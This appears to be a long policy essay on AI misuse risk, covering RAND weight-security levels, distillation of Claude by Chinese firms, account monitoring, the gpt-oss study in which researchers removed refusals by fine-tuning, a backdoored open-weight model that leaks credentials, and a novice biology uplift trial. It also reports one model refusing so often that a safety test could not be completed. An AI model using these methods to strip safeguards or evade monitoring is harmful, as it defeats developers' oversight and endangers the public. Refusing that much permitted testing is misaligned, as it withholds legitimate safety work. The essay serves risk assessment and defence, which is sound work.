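LLaMA's weights leaked online in 2023, within a week of their release to approved researchers. According to CFG, the users who posted them broke the terms on which Meta had shared them. Little besides those terms prevented a researcher who had the file from copying it, so the leak did not require breaking into Meta.

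This kind of control weakens with every recipient. If each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the file on, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

RAND recommends that developers have employees work with a model's weights through software that makes them hard to copy. Limiting how fast servers can send out data would also slow a theft, because the files are large. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy out, and somebody may notice in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these speed limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective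 and hinder everyone's work. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and sets a security level (SL) for each. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes.

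| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten professionals, several months; or one insider with much less money and skill | Up to $1 million |
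| SL4 | State agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also stop the attackers in the first two rows. RAND says each of the first four levels would "likely" thwart the attackers in its row, but says only that someone could plausibly claim this for SL5. The most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so a company that is secure only up to SL3 can't assume it is too unimportant to attack.

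To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. A level includes defences against every method that scored above 1 for the attackers it is meant to stop. The scores describe a single attempt against a company with ordinary security, and RAND warns that an attacker who tries many times has a better chance.

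A security level is therefore a judgement about a list of measures, and nobody has measured how often companies at each level have their weights stolen. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. The public record of breaches is too incomplete to settle this, because many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND considers SL5 impossible at present and thinks companies would probably need help from security agencies to reach it.

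Strong security in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten second copy. RAND recommends redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Research techniques are even harder to protect than weights, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can give one away while chatting at a conference. A gang would gain little from a leaked technique, since it would still have to train a model, but a foreign company with plenty of chips could gain a lot.

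### What developers have reached

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. They include security measures meant to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, and it expected the first version of the safeguards to be imperfect.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review from the same year, is sceptical of the industry's claims. The reviewer believes Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 but considers that level inadequate. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the risk but didn't say which attackers it could stop, and the reviewer guesses that its security is slightly above SL2. xAI claimed that a motivated non-state attacker couldn't steal its critical information, which the review calls very implausible.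 The review also criticises Anthropic for excluding some insiders from its security standard just before the company had to meet it. Such an exclusion can matter a lot because an outsider who hacks an insider's computer may get the insider's access.

By 2026, the estimates were a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, meaning they are protected against criminal groups and insiders but not states. That may reflect real progress, or just a difference in judgement between two outsiders. The essay also lists some lapses. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began offering it to selected organisations. Using a model is less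 serious than taking its weights, because the company can shut intruders out once it notices them, but Anthropic had restricted this model specifically to control who could use it.

Anthropic's newer policy covers insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. It also refers to SL4, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though reaching SL4 is much harder than recommending it.

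Outsiders still have to rely mostly on what the companies say. A RAND study of industries such as nuclear power and health care lists verification and enforcement among the four things a system of security rules needs. Anthropic has a trust that can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the trust didn't request one for the August 2026 report.

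### Distillation

By distilling a hosted model, a user turns access that the developer can withdraw into a capability that it can't.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The resellers mixed the companies' prompts with those of unrelated customers and replaced any account that Anthropic banned.

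RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how many requests one customer can make. In this case, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, as many as a busy programmer might send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of another campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

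This evidence is quite specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published only a summary. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accused, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, though their silence isn't an admission.

It is also unclear how much of this was improper. Fortune (2026) described a blurred line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice, and Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. It objects that the companies used false accounts to get what its terms prohibited. Whether the distillation was improper makes no difference to proliferation, because a model learns the same things from answers however its developer obtained them.

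Later accusations came with less public evidence. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable.

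### How much ability passes to the student

Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't give a measurement of how much. To measure this, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with an American model's answers and one without, and compare them. The accused companies could do this, but they have no obvious reason to publish the result.

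The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model improves, since a thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model a great deal. The improvement also depends on what the student's developer asks for. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student trained with such a grader can keep improving through feedback on its own attempts, without having to imitate the teacher's.

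A student model can't learn from answers that the teacher model refuses to give, and Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks may be an example. But the student's developer can teach it the missing skill directly. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Filters on a hosted model can therefore delay a rival with good engineers, but probably not for very long. They would work for much longer against a gang that can only copy answers.

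### Checking who the users are

Identity checks work best against people who act alone and have something to lose. An amateur who has shown his passport may think twice, and the police will know where to find him. The checks are much weaker against anyone who can use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have identified the legitimate customer, not the thieves.

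Vetted access is a stricter limit, under which the developer gives a model's most dangerous abilities only to people or organisations it has approved. This is a sensible way to serve a hospital's security team without giving everyone the same abilities, but the developer must also trust each partner's employees and contractors, as the Mythos incident showed.

Limiting access also works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to its security partners for just two weeks before publishing the weights, after which anyone could use the model without the company's approval. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an ongoing registration requirement for their models with the strongest hacking skills.

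A developer can also leave a gap in its own system. Anthropic pays outside contractors to chat with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says in its own report that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for.

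The same setting also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges, so the lack of alarms from this group during those eleven months is no evidence that they behaved well. Someone would have to check the raw transcripts to find out. The episode shows that a safeguard can pass its tests and still be missing where people are using the model, though it doesn't show that any contractor sought a weapon.

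### What monitoring can catch

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed seven kinds of misuse that it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, one of them in biology. It banned and reported some users for working with Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted by CBS News.

This is good evidence that monitoring can find worrying biological work that the filters have let through. Monitoring can also give the authorities a lead that nobody would have had if the users had been running a downloaded model at home. The evidence about the danger is weaker, because "could support" describes what the work might be useful for, and a vaccine researcher's questions could fit that description too. The number of accounts a company catches also doesn't show how many it missed. A company could get some idea by having testers pose as attackers, without telling the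 monitoring team, and counting how many of them the team finds.

The cyber cases in the same disclosure show how late detection can come. Anthropic found that a group, which it links to Russian espionage, had used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group had stolen a database with more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Monitoring can catch even a state's hackers, but only after they have done considerable damage. A ban then delays them while they get new accounts or move to another model. That delay is better than nothing against data theft, but a ban may achieve little against someone developing a pathogen if they already have the crucial answers.

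Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic would also have found none if it had failed to notice the attackers.

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed-weight models. Such use is easier to document because the companies that run closed models keep logs and publish reports on what they find, while a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such record. Investigators who seized the computer might find the model, but they would first have to identify him. The documented cases are therefore not good evidence that criminals prefer closed models.

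### Models that do not refuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test with it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer biology questions than American models did. This is a milder result than SaferAI's, and the two organisations presumably asked different questions.

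Someone who wanted GLM-5.2's help with an attack would not have needed to know how to get round a refusal. A perfect model would not necessarily have refused everything, though, since defenders make many of the same requests.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so training an open-weight model to refuse does little against a determined criminal. It can still deter curious or careless people, and it helps companies that want to offer the model to the public. A company that hosts the model can also add its own filters and monitoring. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend such measures in a joint paper, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

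### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, while a failed attack proves much less. If a tester makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, it could be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts of the same kind would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

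Using a safeguard test to predict real attacks means assuming that attackers will do what the testers did. Real attackers choose their methods, learn from each failure and share what works. A thousand attempts by people who all know the same tricks may provide hardly any evidence about a trick that none of them knows. If testers fail to break a safeguard, that is evidence about attackers with roughly the same skill, time and access, and it gets weaker as new methods appear. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's safeguards, for example, it measured only attacks made through prompts. This would be a reasonable test of a hosted service, but someone with a downloaded copy can also attack the model in other ways.

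If a competent student fails to break into a company's systems, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, so RAND's security levels specify who should do the testing. At SL3, a company should hire an elite outside team, give it the designs and the code, and have it play the part of an insider. At SL4, the testers should also have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

The failure also has to be real. To the company, an undetected break-in looks the same as no attempt. This is a bigger problem when a company cites years without a known theft as proof of good security than when it hires testers, who will say if they succeeded.

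### Stopping a novice and stopping a state

| Control | Whom it can stop or seriously delay | Who can probably get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters on a hosted model | Novices and opportunists | Patient experts; anyone with another capable model |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Lone amateurs and criminals without false accounts | Groups that use resellers, stolen keys or a vetted partner's access |
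| Monitoring and bans | Users who misuse the model repeatedly, including some distillers | Someone who needs only a few answers; anyone running a private copy |
| Weight security at SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders | State agencies |
| Refusals in a downloaded model | Casual users | Anyone willing to remove them |

A filter that blocks a novice's questions may stop him completely, because he can't break into a data centre, train a model or bribe an employee. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 filters as mainly a defence against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise" who want chemical or biological weapons. The filters can work well against these people even if they do little to stop an intelligence agency.

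An agency with 100 specialists and a year can try to get past every limit in the table, and needs only one of them to fail. It can buy accounts from a reseller while it looks for an employee whose debts it could exploit. It may not need the hosted model, because it has its own experts and perhaps a national company with a model nearly as good. Better filters would hardly hinder it, but weight security at SL4 or above could. Outside reviewers place the leading companies below that level.

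Controls that work against novices also depend on what more capable groups do with their own copies. If one developer publishes the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills, or a state steals such a model and somebody posts it online, filters on hosted models no longer protect anyone from a lone amateur.

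## How much wider access helps a harmful actor

Keeping a dangerous model from a lone amateur matters only if the model would change what he can do. If it only gives him instructions he could have found on Wikipedia, he gains nothing. A model that also spots his mistakes and explains how to correct them might keep him going when he would otherwise have given up. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

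Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security for judging it. (A foundation model is roughly the same thing as a general-purpose model.) Their method has six steps:

1. Threat: say what the harm is, who would cause it, how, and with what resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm people can cause without open-weight models.
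3. Existing defences: list what already protects the victims, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: find out what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of defence: judge whether defenders could deal with the addition, perhaps by using the same models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They conclude that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models add risk, without claiming that the studies were wrong.

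Much of the confusion begins at the first step, because people discuss "cyber risk" as one threat when finding flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. Some threats are also easy to overlook. For example, an attacker can alter an open-weight model and post it for others to download. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. This kind of attacker benefits from open weights even if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

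### The six steps applied to browser flaws

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that can exploit flaws in web browsers, and the gang with two programmers wants to take over office computers by sending people a link.

A real model, GLM-5.3, comes close to this. The code of a security fix for the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can use it to identify the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that worked on six Firefox releases and required only one click from the victim, at costs of roughly $1,000.

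The existing risk is considerable. Criminals have long had fuzzers and free attack toolkits such as Metasploit, and some now have AI as well. RUSI cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to develop the attack. Existing defences include rewards for reporting flaws, and layers of protection that stop an attacker who gets through one layer from going further.

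In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and they judged the marginal risk low. Epoch AI's result shows that an open-weight model can now do part of this work for about as much as RAND expects an amateur to spend. But the result measures only what the model can do, and marginal risk also depends on what the gang could have done without it. If the gang could have got the same attack from an older open-weight model for $3,000, the new one saves it $2,000. If the gang would otherwise have needed a specialist it couldn't find or afford, the new model makes the attack possible.

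A browser's maker can defend against this fairly easily. It can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and it can run the same model on its own code before attackers do. A waterworks with old control software can do neither, so the same model can pose a small marginal risk to one victim and a large one to another.

The 2024 verdict also depended on assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues state openly. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Citing the verdict today requires checking whether those assumptions still hold.

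The result also depends on what the model is compared with. It adds a lot compared with a search engine, but it may add less compared with a hosted model of equal skill, because the hosting company can't easily tell a gang from a security team. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release could then weaken the safeguards on the hosted model that the developer used for comparison.

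The method can also show that openness adds considerable marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues found when they applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but once an open image model has been trained to depict a particular person, someone with no skill can use it. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop the spread of open image models, because they run on an ordinary laptop or phone and are already widespread. They recommend acting against the specially trained versions and the websites that distribute the images.

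### When every release looks small

Once a model is public, people count the risk it adds as part of the existing risk when they judge the next model. Suppose a gang has a 2% chance of carrying out a certain attack in a given year, and each new open-weight model raises that chance by a fifth. The chance is 2.4% after the first release and 12.4% after the tenth, about six times the original figure. Yet no single release adds more than about two percentage points, so each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

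Wallace and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's gpt-oss, warn that a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any clear jump. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk, meaning the total rather than the amount each release adds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, gives a similar warning and recommends that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.

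The same framework would let developers compare a model with the best closed models to decide how thoroughly to test it. Under it, a model far below the closed frontier needs only simplified tests and industry self-regulation. But that frontier moves too, so a model that would have needed the strictest testing two years ago may now count as far below it. The framework also sets fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, but a developer that tests only lightly may not discover that its model has crossed one.

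Competition makes this worse. If two companies have equally capable models, the second to publish can say that its release adds almost nothing to what a harmful actor can already do. If each expects the other to publish, both can make this argument before either has published. Each may be right about its own decision, yet the capability becomes public only because at least one of them acts on the argument.

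### Fixed baselines and absolute thresholds

Marginal risk is a reasonable test for deciding whether to release a single model. If anyone can already download a model with a certain capability, withholding another that is equally good at it prevents little harm and denies the public any benefits the second model would have brought. But the test was designed for one release, and it becomes a problem when governments or whole industries use it as their policy for all releases.

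One solution is a fixed baseline, where developers compare every model with the tools available on a chosen date, say 1 January 2023, whatever others have published since. In the example above, the tenth developer would have to report a sixfold increase. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this, since they say an analysis can use baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones. A fixed baseline helps a government see how much the danger has grown in total. It is less helpful to the tenth developer, who would have to answer for nine earlier releases that it can't undo. The comparison must also account for new defences, or it will show the danger growing even when hospitals have become much harder to attack.

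Another solution is an absolute threshold, a level of capability at which nobody should publish a model, whatever else is available. The proposed ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills is an example. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is also meant to be absolute. A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that enables them to create known biological threats. But counterfactual uplift is measured against what novices could do without the model, which depends on what they can already download. Such a threshold is absolute only if its definition specifies which other tools novices are assumed to have.

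After one company has published a model above an absolute threshold, the rule still stops others from publishing similar models, which harms users and has a smaller benefit. Some benefit remains because two models with equal scores may differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention differences in how easy a model is to retrain and run, and in how often it produces false information.

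### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues observe that other developers had estimated the danger of open-weight models by how often the models refused unsafe requests. An attacker can remove the refusals, so OpenAI's researchers retrained the model themselves, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could alter gpt-oss extensively but could not have built it.

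They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities were unaffected. They then gave it the special training in biology and hacking. For example, to teach it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another model insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them.

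Human experts scored about 20% on one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the special training it scored higher than the experts.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

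The special training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Both findings, the first about an absolute threshold and the second about marginal risk, contributed to the decision to publish.

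The study was much better than counting refusals, but its comparisons were slightly uneven. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, which would probably have improved too. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. The comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most help an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. The public never had that version, so the comparison probably understates how much gpt-oss added to the help already available.

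Wallace and colleagues also say they may not have reached the model's limits. They had fairly little training data, used simple supporting software, and did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. And OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence.

The results have also become outdated quickly. In 2025, retrained gpt-oss couldn't complete a simulated network attack, which was fairly reassuring about open-weight models in general. A year later, GLM-5.3 could complete some attacks of this kind without special training. Gpt-oss is now one of the older models a developer can compare with a new release to find that the release adds little to what is already available.

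### Testing for the strongest attacker

Few criminals have a million dollars for computing, as OpenAI's hypothetical attacker does, but anyone who retrains a model can post the result for people with less skill to use. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai divides potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with about the resources of a model developer. A developer has to consider the strongest group that might share a retrained model, even if most attackers are much weaker.

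The framework cites studies in which filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data made models much harder to retrain for harm. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the improvement at about tenfold, but adds that current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training. Filtering was less effective for OpenAI, which roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A developer that filters its data therefore still has to test whether the knowledge is missing.

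People on different sides of the debate about openness support testing altered versions of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such testing as necessary for judging real-world risk. Its co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who wants to ban the publication of the most dangerous models, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped devise the six steps. Under the framework, developers would also repeat the tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods, the tools a model can use or the form of release.

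In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", which has four requirements. They checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against these requirements. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

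This makes marginal risk harder to estimate for everyone. To work out what a new model adds, a developer must know what attackers can already do with existing models, and has to guess if nobody has tested those properly. Poor testing doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous, since a badly tested model can still be harmless.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Even a good test of a model shows only what the model can do, not how well a harmful actor could act on its answers. An uplift trial measures how much difference a model makes to people's performance. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI models or only the ordinary internet, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may already be more capable or more determined.

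Two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Neither study involved laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before the start, in how to use AI models. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

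Half of the participants could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other half could use the internet, but with all AI tools blocked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This is very weak evidence either way, because only nine people succeeded in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

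The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The tasks proved much harder, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from a starting rate of 6.6%, and hardly anyone could afford to run a laboratory trial that large.

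Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The upper limit is probably the most useful result, because it makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for these people, models and tasks.

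Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps that made up the tasks, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Partial progress matters because a real attacker could continue past eight weeks, but it is only a guess that people who get further would eventually finish.

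### Why high scores gave so little help

Leading models were already beating experts on biology tests in 2025, so a larger effect would not have been surprising. The participants' chat records partly explain why it wasn't larger. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't recognise the mistakes. An expert who asks precise questions and discards bad answers gets more from the same model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like better than a description does.

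Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well may take more skill than the participants had or developed. If so, people with some training, such as biology graduates, may gain the most from AI, and a trial of novices doesn't measure how much they gain.

The trial was also harder than a real attack in some ways and easier in others. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas a terrorist could do both. But they had a stocked laboratory and separate tasks, so they didn't have to buy suspicious materials or combine the steps into a whole project.

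The trial doesn't show what the models of 2026 can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools have made far fewer errors with DNA sequences, where many participants got stuck. A model that gets the sequences right might help novices much more. Or they might get past that step and fail at the next one because they lack hands-on practice, and the result would hardly change. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

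The results may be more informative about open-weight models than about frontier models. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, the best open-weight models published between late 2025 and mid-2026 were roughly as capable as the closed models in the trial. This estimate is rough because the best measurements of the lag don't cover laboratory biology.

### Crimes on record

Records of real misuse have an advantage over experiments because the offenders had real motives and overcame real obstacles. Besides Google's report, RUSI cites a June 2026 Anthropic analysis of the growing use of AI to write malware and steal passwords and data. RUSI also mentions a fraud network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams until OpenAI disrupted it.

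Such records seldom show marginal risk, because nobody knows what the offenders would have done without AI. Fraudsters ran romance scams long before ChatGPT. To estimate the difference AI made, investigators would need to compare, for example, how many victims the same network reached per worker before and after it started using a model. The records also miss most private use of open weights.

Sexual images are the exception. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Casper reports that offenders who make child abuse images prefer open models because they can run them offline, where moderation is unlikely. The effect of open weights is quite clear in these cases, since offenders use them specifically to avoid the controls on hosted services.

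These cases provide little evidence about biological attacks. An abusive image does harm as soon as someone creates or shares it, while someone with instructions for growing a pathogen still has to succeed in the laboratory. Attempts at mass murder are also rare, so we would expect a few years without a recorded AI-assisted biological attack if AI made no difference, and probably also if it had doubled a very small risk.

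### How far to trust each kind of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | What a model can do on set tasks | Before release | Can overstate the help to novices; can understate what a retrained model can do |
| Uplift trials | How much more people achieve with a model | Months later | Too few successes; newer models may differ |
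| Records of misuse | What offenders did | Usually after the harm | Miss private use; rarely show what would have happened without AI |

A developer deciding whether to publish a model usually has only test scores from which to estimate how much it would help an attacker. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that high scores can greatly exaggerate the help a novice gets. But the gpt-oss study shows that a model can score zero and still have an ability that anyone with the right skills can bring out. It would therefore be unsafe to lower every score to account for the difficulty of laboratory work.

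A developer of closed models could run a trial on its own model while the weights are private. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, less than most estimates of the capability lag, but the paper did not appear until six months after the work ended. If the developer shared early results, governments and other developers could have them before anyone published an equivalent open-weight model.

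Test scores are more trustworthy for hacking than for biology. A test that has a model break into a computer is close to a real attack, because the model carries out most of the steps itself and either succeeds or fails. Epoch AI did not need to recruit novices to check whether GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked. A real attacker would still need to get victims to click on a malicious link and avoid being caught. But he would not need manual skill, and he could run the same model on the same code as often as he could pay to.

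## Whether defenders can prepare in time

Defenders can also use capable models to find flaws in their own code. If they fix a flaw everywhere before an attacker finds it, the attacker can't exploit it. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define it for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of actors. AI could therefore favour defence in web browsers while favouring offence in waterworks.

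### Who finds a flaw first

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the race for zero days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D)/N

zero days. Suppose there are 100 flaws and a new tool makes both sides ten times better at searching. If each side used to find 5 flaws, the attacker's zero days rise from about 5 to 25. If each used to find 10, they fall from 9 to none.

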